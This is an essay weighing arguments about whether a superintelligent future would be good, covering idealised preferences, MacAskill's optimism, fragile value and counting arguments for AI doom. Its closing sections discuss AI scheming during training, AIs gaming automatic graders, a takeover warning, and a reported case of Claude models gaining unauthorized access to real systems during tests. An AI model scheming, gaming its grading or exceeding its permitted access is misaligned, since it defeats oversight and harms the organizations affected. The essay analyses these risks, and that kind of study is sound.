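We can satisfy a want by changing the world or by changing the want itself. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a superintelligence that has to satisfy as many human desires as possible. Our desires conflict, even within one person, so no world could satisfy them all. It might be easier for the machine to alter our brains until all we want is to lie quietly on the ground.

This outcome is desirable under the third premise, because people want to lie on the ground and are doing so. Nearly everyone would reject that conclusion, but it is harder to explain what is wrong with it. The premise does not specify when we have to want X. Suppose people want comfort and self-government, and machines give them only comfort. Two generations later, nobody cares about self-government. The grandchildren then have everything they want, although their grandparents got only one of the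 two things they wanted.

If we judged a change only by what people wanted before it, we would have to condemn many changes that now seem like improvements. Plenty of people in the 16th century, for example, would have been appalled by religious tolerance. But we can't judge only by what people want afterward either, because then a world where people had come to want only to lie on the ground would count as perfect.

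It seems better to ask how the wants changed. A person who stops wanting revenge because she has learned more about its effects differs from one whose brain a machine has adjusted for its own convenience. Many people also have desires about their desires. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, so removing her craving would be a change she wants.

Mary's approval isn't a perfect safeguard, though. Suppose she agrees to 200 small changes, each of which leaves 99% of her remaining original wants as they were. By the end, only about 13% of her original wants are left. She might have been horrified by that result at the start, even though she approved every step.

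### Who "we" are

People want different things from the future, but they all have to live in the same one. Goertzel found nothing close to agreement about what would make a post-human world good, even among enthusiasts for radical technology. By his account, Kurzweil often seems to picture something like the present world without death, disease or poverty, while Yudkowsky wants to preserve what is humane and others care less about whether human life continues.

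We can't always find out what "we" want by majority vote. Suppose a third of people rank a world of long-lived humans first, a world of digital minds second and a return to wilderness last. Another third rank digital minds first, wilderness second and humans last. The rest rank wilderness first, humans second and digital minds last. Two-thirds then prefer humans to digital minds, two-thirds prefer digital minds to wilderness, and two-thirds prefer wilderness to humans. Whichever world we get, a majority would have preferred a different one.

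Goertzel accepts that people's wills conflict too much for everyone to have free choice. When two beings want incompatible things, he would side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. This may be a good rule, but it replaces the third premise, because the loser does not get what she wants and the outcome is desirable for some other reason.

Bargaining has its own dangers. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* includes a case that Thomas Cederborg pointed out. Imagine that people negotiate over the future and that, if they fail to agree, one person picked at random decides everything. One per cent of them sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, the other 99% can expect

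0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

if the talks fail. They would be slightly better off with nothing at all. The 1% can therefore demand the entire future in return for not harming anyone.

People can also be wrong about what others want, which matters if a small group chooses X for everyone. In one study that the Happier Lives Institute cites, charity donors guessed that homeless people would rate their psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, at 6.8 out of 10 and their physical needs at 8.8. The homeless people rated both at about 8.5. A kind developer who gave the world food and medicine might also underestimate how much people need meaning and purpose.

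### What we would want if we knew more

Some of these failures happen because people want things based on false beliefs. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man named Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If you know this and hand him box A, you give him what he asked for but don't really help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was his "volition".

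Muehlhauser and Helm class this idea among what philosophers call "ideal preference" theories. According to these theories, something is good for you if you would want it under better conditions, such as being fully informed and having thought it through. We can repair the third premise by letting X be what we would want under those conditions. A patient who knew how much a transplant would improve her life could decide whether it was worth moving away from her family.

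Better conditions can include a change in character as well as more knowledge. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder, because Fred wants to become a person who would reject it.

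Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed together. The superintelligence would act only where these improved wishes agreed. A strong wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

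Replacing "everything we care about" with our idealised wants fixes the third premise but doesn't help the second, because the fulfilment of those wants is just as hard to guarantee. Somebody would still have to build a superintelligence that acts on them, and Yudkowsky considered that harder than deciding what the goal should be. Arbital describes the proposal as far too difficult for a first attempt at a superintelligence.

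### Whether better-informed people would agree

Informed people might still want different things, though Muehlhauser and Helm hope that knowledge would bring them closer together. They imagine one man who wants to worship Jesus and another who wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither exists, they would have less to disagree about. A believer would question the example, but it shows how knowledge can settle a disagreement that depends on facts. Knowledge would not settle Vinge and Kelly's disagreement about the growing mind, which was not about facts.

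A partial answer from an Arbital article is that nearly everybody might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagree about pizza toppings. A superintelligence could then prevent the paperclip outcome and let people choose their own pizza. If a method of idealising people found no agreement even about the paperclips, the article suggests that the method would be flawed.

That seems fair for paperclips, but it would be a bad general rule. If every failure to agree counted against the method, no result could show that informed people really want different things. Arbital also warns that a project that kept trying definitions until one gave acceptable answers would probably end up with the one whose flaws were best hidden.

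Judging a future requires less agreement than designing one. Suppose three idealised people rate the baseline at 20 and a certain future at 90, 60 and 30. All three think the future is better than the baseline, even though they disagree a good deal about how good it is and might each design something quite different. If the last person's rating fell to 10, they would no longer agree that the future is better, and we would need some way to weigh one person's wants against another's.

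### Whether we can know our idealised wants

Yudkowsky names three problems that can arise in working out a person's volition. "Spread" means that the volition could turn out in several different ways. "Muddle" means that it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might need years of education to understand some of his other idealised wants, and a few might never make sense to him.

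The future after superintelligence may be so distant from our present lives that we cannot understand what our idealised selves would want. We could describe it only as "whatever they would want", so we could not check whether a future provides it, and the argument would fail at its first premise.

Still, some idealised wants are easy to know. Fred might come from a remote island and not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Yudkowsky is sure that Fred would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips. This seems right, because Fred wants his family to live and no plausible education would change that. We can similarly rule out many futures without knowing what our wiser selves would choose. Confirming that a future contains everything they would want is much harder.

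### Why their wants should count for us

Even if we knew what our idealised selves wanted, it might not be good for us. A version of you that had read everything might be bored by your friends, but that doesn't mean you should drop them. One solution is to ask what this informed version would want for you as you are now. She might want you to keep your friends and stop smoking.

Another danger is that people will use someone's supposed volition to overrule her. Yudkowsky thinks that when one human tries to help another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should end the matter, because we are too bad at working out what our friends would want and too fond of interfering. He is more willing to let a superintelligence overrule someone, because he doubts that obeying Fred would help him if his wish was about to kill him.

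A deeper objection is that better-informed people might want something bad. A cruel person may remain cruel after learning every fact, and people might agree on a future that suits them but harms animals. Arbital suggests that a minority who cared strongly about animals could prevent this, since most people would have little to gain from hurting them. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on what people happen to care about. Yudkowsky defines what is right as what we would want under ideal conditions, so for him the third premise cannot be false. Anyone who thinks cruelty would be wrong even if everyone's idealised self approved of it will reject that definition.

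Yudkowsky recommends listening more carefully to "no" than to "yes" when the wants of our future selves are far removed from our own. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

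This is sensible advice for someone deciding what to do, because someone who refuses can usually still accept later. It is less clearly right for someone judging a future. If we trust our wiser selves when they say we would hate a future, we should trust them equally when they say we would love it.

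## Are good futures likelier because people aim at good things?

People often misjudge what will satisfy them. But they sometimes produce good things just because they are good, and rarely produce bad things just because they are bad. In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill bases an argument for optimism on this difference. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (*Bioethics*, 2024), Persson and Savulescu report his view that even the worst atrocities have typically been a means to some other end, or a side effect of pursuing one. He suggests that even sadists may act partly to keep power or display their status.

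MacAskill concludes that "eutopia", the best possible future, is much more likely than "anti-eutopia", the worst. A galaxy full of happy people could come about simply because people wanted to be happy and had the means, but a galaxy full of misery is harder to explain because almost nobody wants one. He takes this as some reason to think the expected value of the future is positive, even though he believes anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good.

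To use this argument, we need to know roughly what people will want and whether they will be able to get it, but not what they will build or whether they will live on planets or in computers. Bostrom's track hypothesis also relies on motives, but we can't use it to predict anything until we know which value will win. MacAskill needs only the weaker claim that powerful people will aim at good things far more often than at bad ones. Even so, in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation he co-founded, he described the arguments on both sides of this question as "pretty weak" evidence.

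### The futures in between

Most possible futures are neither eutopia nor anti-eutopia. MacAskill said in the interview that in an enormous number of them we would lose almost all of our potential and end up close to zero in value, perhaps slightly above or below.

Those small values matter because such futures are so likely. On a scale where eutopia is worth 1, extinction 0 and anti-eutopia −5, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 0.1% chance of anti-eutopia together contribute 0.05 − 0.005, or 0.045, to the expected value. The futures in between have the other 94.9% of the probability. If they are worth 0.05 on average, the total expected value is about 0.09, but if they are worth −0.05, it is slightly below zero. Persson and Savulescu make the same objection without numbers, pointing out that eutopia could be much more likely than anti-eutopia while some moderately bad future is more likely than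 either.

Motives are a weaker guide to the middle, because much of what happens there is not anyone's aim. The same is true of the past. By MacAskill's rough count in the 80,000 Hours interview, fish have lived about 80% of all the years vertebrates have ever lived, amphibians and reptiles nearly all the rest, and humans less than a thousandth of a percent. Whether life has been good so far therefore depends largely on what it is like to be a fish, and nobody set out to make that good or bad. MacAskill guesses it is about neutral most of the time.

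### Harm that nobody wanted

Factory farming shows how bad a side effect can become. There were no factory farms in 1900. By 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in them. Hardly anyone involved wants chickens to suffer, but people want cheap meat, and crowding chickens into sheds is a cheap way to produce it.

MacAskill's claim about motives is true of this case, but the result may be bad overall. If cheap meat makes each of 8 billion people better off by 1 unit a year, the harm outweighs the benefit when each of the 70 billion animals loses more than about 0.11 units over its short life. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think that the suffering may cancel most or all of the gains humans have made, and that the world may therefore be no better now than it was centuries ago.

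In *Is the future good in expectation?*, trish, a listener to the interview, found the contrast between altruists and sadists unpersuasive. A reader who replied was more optimistic about the future, but granted that selfish people might simply want factory-farmed meat, with the torture of animals as a by-product.

MacAskill partly allows for this by distinguishing agents, who make plans, from patients, who are conscious but cannot control their circumstances. He thinks human lives have been getting better since the Industrial Revolution, while animals in factory farms have clearly worse lives than animals had before. He guesses that the world is still improving overall. The argument from motives is much stronger for agents, who can pursue their own good, than for patients, who have to rely on others caring about them.

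Many future moral patients may be digital. 80,000 Hours quotes MacAskill as saying that AI models are now property and will by default stay property even if they become conscious. Past victims of oppression helped end it by protesting and organising, which chickens cannot do. Similarly, a company might design digital workers who never complain, and then nobody would protest on their behalf unless outsiders noticed that something was wrong.

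He answers that kindness may take very few of a rich world's resources. He imagines one group that wants great monuments in its own honour and will create workers to build them. Another group asks it to make the workers happy, and the first agrees because this takes almost no extra resources. If most people are indifferent, some are kind and almost none are cruel, the kind ones can improve things a good deal without much resistance.

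This is plausible for harms that take few resources to avoid, as long as the kind people have something to bargain with and know that the workers can suffer. Kind people have had less success improving the lives of chickens, partly because better conditions still make meat noticeably more expensive.

### Whether harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu accept that people rarely do harm for its own sake, but object that it is easier to do harm than good. Anyone with a car in a crowded city could kill or injure many people, but could not as easily save that many. A living body or an ecosystem works only while many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. A good life also needs food, shelter and medicine every day, whereas death, once caused, lasts without further effort.

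Persson and Savulescu infer that accidents and side effects will usually be harmful. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they will risk great harm to strangers for smaller benefits to their own circle. Persson and Savulescu add that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no device that could do a comparable amount of good. Vaccines are arguably an exception, although they took decades and the cooperation of millions of people to do that much good, while a bomb can kill in seconds.

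Their argument gives us good reason to fear ruin, but less reason to fear anti-eutopia. An accident might leave a civilization extinct, or small and poor. But a galaxy of miserable people would need energy, food and repairs, just as a happy one would, and it is hard to see how an accident could keep supplying them. Someone would have to do that, probably because they profited from it, as farmers do when they feed chickens that live badly.

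Greater intelligence should therefore help with some unintended harms more than others. A more capable civilization would make fewer mistakes, but it might keep causing side effects that it understood and did not mind.

Persson and Savulescu think people need to become less partial, if necessary by biological means. This would mean changing the motives that MacAskill's argument depends on.

### Cruel rulers and altered minds

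If a few people come to control the future, their motives will matter much more than everybody else's. Suppose 1% of people are cruel, and cruel people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top. A ruler then has about a 9% chance of being cruel. If rulers no longer aged, a cruel one could stay in power indefinitely.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he would have been very worried if Nero or Caligula had developed artificial general intelligence, even if it had stayed under human control. He also guessed that nobody has ever come to power and immediately hired moral philosophers and other advisers to change their own ideology. Still, even a cruel emperor usually wants things besides other people's suffering, such as palaces and praise, and someone who devoted a whole galaxy to suffering would have to care about little else.

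More radically, future minds may not have our motives at all. People might find a treatment that reduces fear and anger but also makes them slightly more impulsive. Being more impulsive, they might then choose a next treatment that their grandparents would have thought reckless. Nobody today could say what their descendants would want after thousands of such choices. Governments might also alter people to make them obedient, perhaps making them hostile to outsiders in the process. If minds ran on computers, these changes could be as simple as adjusting a setting.

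A very powerful world government might be able to prevent all this, but the outcome would then depend on who ran it. If technology stagnated, our present motives would remain a fairly good guide to the future, but few people who expect superintelligence also expect stagnation. Someone who finds these possibilities likely might reasonably be agnostic and say that human kindness today is almost no evidence about whether the distant future will be good.

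However, some motives may be more likely than others to survive mind modification. Persson and Savulescu argue that pleasure by itself could not attract one person and repel another, so any difference in their reactions must come from something else. If they are right, altered minds would probably still want to be happy, but nothing similar guarantees that they would want anyone else to be happy. Mind modification is therefore less of a threat to the future's agents than to its patients, the beings affected by what agents do.

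Being unsure whether motives like ours will survive may also leave us more pessimistic than it first appears. Suppose that if they do survive, the two extremes have the combined expected value from the earlier example, 0.045. If they don't, and each extreme then has a 1% chance, the combined value is 0.01 − 0.05, or −0.04. Overall, the extremes raise the future's expected value only if our motives have more than about a 47% chance of surviving.

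### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much of the possible value a surviving civilization would achieve. They use "eutopia" less strictly than the 2022 book, for any future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one, and call a future "mostly-great" if it is at least 50% as good as the best. They argue that even a mostly-great future is a narrow target, which we would be unlikely to hit without trying.

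"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely on Earth and beyond it. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Most of us would gladly accept this future, yet on several moral views it would lose most of the value available. If a world is better the more happy people it contains, this one is far too small, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If only pleasure matters, its inhabitants waste much of their effort on art and scholarship. If knowledge and friendship matter too, a civilization of blissful machines would fall short instead. The people in any of these worlds might be content and never notice what was missing.

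MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a simple model of how one flaw can do so much damage, which resembles Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile. They let the value of the future be the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With *N* factors,

expected value = (1/2)ᴺ.

Multiplying five factors that each average 0.5 gives an average score of about 0.03. About one future in a thousand scores above 0.48, and the average future is about 6.5% as good as one with that score.

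The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A civilization wise enough to treat digital minds well might also treat animals well and use space wisely. If all five factors always had the same value, the expected value would be 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times what it is when they are independent. We have little idea how strongly such factors are correlated, so the model is better for explaining fragility than for supporting a particular number.

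The claim also depends on how we measure value. If common-sense utopia is less than half as good as eutopia, then a coin toss between eutopia and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would find that absurd, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. They add that a person could think the gamble is better and still think it wrong to take.

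They reply that it is hard to state a moral view that avoids this result. One could say that value has a ceiling and that common-sense utopia comes close to it. But if good and bad things have separate limits, a civilization spanning 10²² stars could fail to be mostly great because of suffering around a single star. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a future with a million galaxies of suffering, exactly balanced by happiness, would be worth nothing, yet adding one pleasant solar system would make it mostly great.

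These difficulties are real, but someone might reasonably be more confident that the coin toss is a bad bet than in any theory about galaxies. For that person, a wider range of futures would count as good than the essay suggests.

### Whether people would converge on the good

An outcome that few possible futures contain can still be likely if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at flight. People might similarly aim at the best future if most of those with power came to agree on what it was and cared enough to pursue it.

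Caring about particular good things would not be enough. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes this is best. If she learned that something else was better, she might keep helping the poor anyway. The engineers in the analogy change their designs when they find a wing doesn't work, and a civilization looking for the best future would have to be just as willing to change its plans.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would do this. People with very different moral views agree that health and wealth are good, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With enough technology, a hedonist might want undifferentiated bliss, which would seem nearly worthless to someone who wants people to have projects and fulfil them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close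 together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

They also argue that the problem persists whether or not morality has true answers. If it does, the truth might seem so strange that people would refuse to act on it, or avoid learning it. If it doesn't, people who start with different intuitions have no particular reason to reach the same moral views.

History gives us little reason to expect that people will aim at good things as societies advance. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that petitions against slavery got almost no signatures in the Netherlands, although it was arguably the first modern economy. He thinks the world could have reached today's technology with slavery still widespread. In the same interview, he allowed that people might be drawn to moral truth over time, so that a civilization with excellent chemistry would also have excellent ethics, but he gave this less weight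 than some of his colleagues did.

Wealth might help, since a person who already has everything she wants for herself may spend the rest on others. Forethought tests this idea by looking at billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence that wealth does not automatically make people generous, since some billionaires may plan to give more later. Future technology may also offer people far more expensive ways to please themselves.

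### Trade and threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a minority who want whatever is best and can trade for it. Perhaps most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a few want as many happy beings as possible. If the majority take the Milky Way and the few take the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Some groups could also share resources. For example, a group that values bliss and one that values wisdom might create beings who have both.

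Trade is less useful when both sides want as much as possible for incompatible purposes. Two groups that each want the universe to worship a different god may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Forethought guesses, very roughly, that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who want ever more resources as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, only about one in a hundred of those who want ever more resources would be, and not all of those altruists would be right about what is best.

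Threats could make things much worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he has fewer resources for doing good, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat.

Threats are perhaps the most serious exception to MacAskill's original argument. Alice takes no pleasure in suffering, yet she deliberately creates it, or prepares to, because Bob hates it. People who made such threats would have a reason to learn what others consider worst and to become good at producing it. So a future could contain a great deal of deliberate suffering even if no one in it were a sadist.

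Even a few such threats could outweigh everything else. Suppose each 1% of resources normally produces 1 unit of value, but does 50 units of harm when spent on carrying out threats. If 2% of resources are spent that way, the total is 98 − 100, or −2. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which would help people trade with strangers. But the same technology might let Alice bind herself to carry out her threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely, although they consider the problem important. They also warn that trade would achieve less if only a few people held power, or if a majority could ban things that only a minority valued.

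### What 5 to 10 per cent means

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that, if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, some of the arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis then lowered it to between 5% and 10%. No new facts about the future caused these changes, so we should treat the current figure as a rough guess.

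A future worth only 5% of the best feasible one could still be far better than the present. If a world like ours, continued for just as long, were worth 0.1% of the best, that future would be fifty times as good.

The estimate is also an average, and very different prospects can have the same average. A figure of 7% could mean that every surviving future is 7% as good as the best. It could mean a 7% chance of the best future and a 93% chance of one worth nothing. It could also mean a 17% chance of the best future, a 2% chance of one five times as bad as the best is good, and an 81% chance of one worth nothing. The first prospect is certain to beat a baseline of 0.1%. The second will probably be worse than that baseline, and the third could produce a future far worse than one worth nothing.

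MacAskill's figure also doesn't separate futures with superintelligence from futures without it. If surviving futures with superintelligence averaged 7%, and building it carried a 20% risk of extinction, the expected value of building it would be 5.6%. That would be better than a future without it that achieved 3%. But if people could achieve 12% by waiting longer or never building it, building it now would be worse.

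## Are bad futures likelier because most possibilities are bad?

MacAskill's optimism starts from human motives, so it offers little comfort if a superintelligence ends up with a goal that nobody chose. We would then know only that its goal is one of a vast number of possible goals. Some pessimists think this is already enough to expect a bad future. Their reasoning, known as the counting argument, goes like this:

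1. A superintelligence could have any of an enormous number of goals.
2. Very few of those goals, pursued to the full, leave room for what people value.
3. We have no reason to think those few are likelier than the rest.
4. So a future shaped by an unknown goal is probably bad.

The first premise resembles Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. To support the second, a pessimist can point to the fragility of value and to the possibility that a machine might have other uses for the land, energy and materials that people use. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) compares us to ants on a kitchen bench. A person who sprays them with insecticide probably does so because they are in the way, not out of hatred.

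Agar does not think we should be very afraid of superintelligence. He thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support the claim that we could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted us extinct, but not the claim that one is likely to want this. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support the second claim either, because we can't infer how often a goal will occur from the fact that it is possible. The argument that bad futures are likelier because most possibilities are bad therefore depends on assuming that good goals have no special advantage.

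### The lottery ticket and the red barn

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their 2025 book with two predictions that don't require knowing the details. If you buy a lottery ticket, they don't know how you will choose your numbers or which numbers will come up, but they are almost certain you won't win. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, nobody can calculate where each molecule will go, but the ice will melt. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes this passage with approval.

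They claim to have similar knowledge about superintelligence. They don't know when it will arrive or exactly what it will want. But in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, they say they expect it to want something that seems pointless and alien to us, with our extinction as a side effect.

In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, there are about 14 million possible tickets and only one wins the jackpot. If your sister ran the draw and had secretly promised you the prize, you would probably win, even though there would still be 14 million tickets. We can work out the odds by counting tickets only because we know that the machine doesn't favour any of the balls. Similarly, we can't work out the odds of a bad future by counting the goals an AI could have unless we know something about how AIs get their goals.

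In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, another supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, but it might instead like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI was much smarter and could do as it liked.

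Yudkowsky and Soares draw their main evidence from human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, yet hardly anyone queues to donate to a sperm or egg bank. In an online poll, they asked whether people would pay a shady superbeing $1 to put one of their chromosomes into each of a million children. This would spread a person's genes as much as having tens of thousands of children, but about 49% of the more than 1,500 respondents said no. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because some respondents may have distrusted the superbeing.

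Evolution shows that a trained mind can end up with different aims from the ones its training selected for, but human aims are not a random sample of all possible aims. Most of them concern food, sex, safety, status and family, which all helped our ancestors leave descendants. Evolution is also only one case, and not a very close match for AI training. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, grants in *The Problem* that AI training methods are much less random than natural selection. It still expects them to produce unreliable substitutes for the intended goals, and its leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

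Today's AIs learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which might make human values a likelier result. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…* that this doesn't help much. In their comparison, a million monkeys at typewriters will not produce the works of Shakespeare, and almost certainly not even the first act of *Hamlet*, even if somebody corrects their typing errors. But monkeys hit the keys more or less at random. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet nearly every page in a library is readable, because people did not write those pages by typing at random. The comparison is therefore persuasive only to someone who already believes that AI training is more like the monkeys' typing than like human writing.

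### How the answer depends on the division

Without such a belief, the counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The rule works well for dice because manufacturers design them that way, as Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If we instead applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect nearly every throw to leave the die tilted on an edge or a corner.

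The main fault of the principle is that the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. Here are four ways to divide the futures that might follow superintelligence, giving equal probability to every class:

| Classes | Probability of a good future |
|---|---|
| Good; bad | 1/2 |
| Good; extinction; dystopia | 1/3 |
| Good on Earth; good on many planets; good inside computers; bad | 3/4 |
| A million possible goals, ten of which lead to good futures | 1/100,000 |

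The choice of division can reverse a net judgment, even though our knowledge of the future stays the same. Suppose a good future is worth 10 and the baseline 1, and assume for simplicity that every bad future is an extinction worth 0. The first division makes the probability of a good future 1/2, so superintelligence has an expected value of 5, above the baseline. The last makes it 1 in 100,000, so the expected value is 0.0001, below the baseline.

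It isn't clear how to count goals, even if, as a pessimist might object, they are real features of the world while "good" and "bad" are only labels we put on the results. "Make paperclips" and "make paperclips except on Tuesdays" could be two goals or two versions of one. Good goals can be divided in the same way, since a machine could help people every day or every day except Tuesday. If there are infinitely many good and bad goals, counting them does not give a proportion.

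This problem can arise even with physical quantities. Belrose and Pope mention a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubes. Suppose we know only that the sides are at most a metre long, and want the probability that a cube's sides are shorter than half a metre. If every length is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If every face area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4, because a face with half-metre sides has an area of 1/4 square metre. If every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

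The philosopher Michael Huemer tries to rescue the principle by applying it only to the most fundamental quantity, the one that explains the others. If a worker sets the length of each cube with a dial, we should start with length and work out the areas and volumes from it. Belrose and Pope reject this proposal, but it seems a sensible way to choose between divisions. It also weakens the counting argument, because an AI's goals result from its training, which is therefore the more fundamental place to start.

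### Networks that should have learned nothing

Belrose and Pope dispute a counting argument, set out by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, for expecting "scheming". A scheming AI secretly plans to gain power while pretending to share its makers' aims. According to the argument, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well for the time being. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

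Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, never learn anything general. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems that use numbers of up to four digits. These problems have 19,999 possible sums. A network could get all 992 right and give any answers to the rest, and the number of ways to do this has more than 430 million digits. A network picked at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. In practice, networks trained like this learn to add.

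Neural networks can represent bad answers, but ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that such networks exist by deliberately training some to do badly on new data while still doing well on the training data. In one example, an ordinary network scored 98.5% on new data, while very similar networks trained to fail scored below 53%, barely better than guessing.

This is strong evidence against counting every possible result equally. It doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less, because showing that one argument for a danger is bad doesn't show that the danger is small. They give other reasons, but only briefly. One is that networks tend to learn patterns in which small changes of input make little difference, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape.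 Even without scheming, an AI could cause disaster by pursuing a harmful goal openly.

Several critics replied in comments on the essay that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wanted to count the programs that could produce a pattern of answers, because many more programs produce a simple pattern. If each program is a string of 20 ones and zeros, a simple rule that takes up 5 places leaves 15 that can contain anything, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, programs follow the rule. A complicated rule that takes up 18 places leaves only 2 free, so 2², or 4, programs follow it. Counting programs favours the simple rule by about 8,000 to 1, which would explain why networks learn to add.

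It does not follow that they will learn to be good. One critic observed that the simplest goal, perhaps something like "blackness", would be terrible for us. He also noted that training corrects a network that adds wrongly, because its answers get a low score. But an AI that knew it was in training could have any goal and still give the right answers, because doing so would help it survive to pursue that goal later. This is the best reply to the addition example, though it applies only to an AI already capable of such planning. The critic accepted that counting would be very weak evidence if we had other reasons to rule out such planning.

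Another reader answered with a video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). An AI trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the coin was elsewhere in just a couple of per cent of the training rounds, the AI learned to go for the coin. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those rounds, but the AI learned none of them. This is encouraging, although the AI was far too simple to deceive anyone.

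Most of these critics accepted that we cannot just count. We need a measure, which is a way of weighting each possible goal by how likely training is to produce it. If *k* out of *N* goals are good, and training makes each good goal *w* times as likely as each bad one, then

P(good) = *kw* / (*kw* + *N* − *k*).

With ten good goals in a million, a *w* of 1 gives the 1 in 100,000 chance from the table. A *w* of 100,000 gives 50%, and a *w* of a million gives about 91%. These are large advantages, but training favoured correct addition by far more. One defender of counting replied that every reasonable measure he could think of puts most of the weight on goals that differ from ours. He may be right, but this is a claim about how training works, so we would have to look at training to check it.

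### What training rewarded in 2026

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, made such a claim in November 2026 when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also reports on the lectures. Christiano worries that training rewards AIs for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

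Suppose, for example, that an AI writes software and an automatic grader checks it. An honest attempt works 60% of the time, while a fake that only looks right passes 10% of the time. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so it favours honest work. If the tasks get harder, so that honest attempts work only 5% of the time while fakes still pass 10% of the time, training favours faking. A better grader that passed only 1% of fakes would make training favour honest work again.

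We can follow this reasoning without counting any goals, and it gives us some idea of what to do. But in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and similar fixes to help only for the next few generations of AI. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AIs will find a solution themselves.

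There is also evidence from what AIs have done. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude AI models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic added a fourth case in September, in an assessment of the models' behaviour. It had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it a real connection. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, but found no attempt at concealment.

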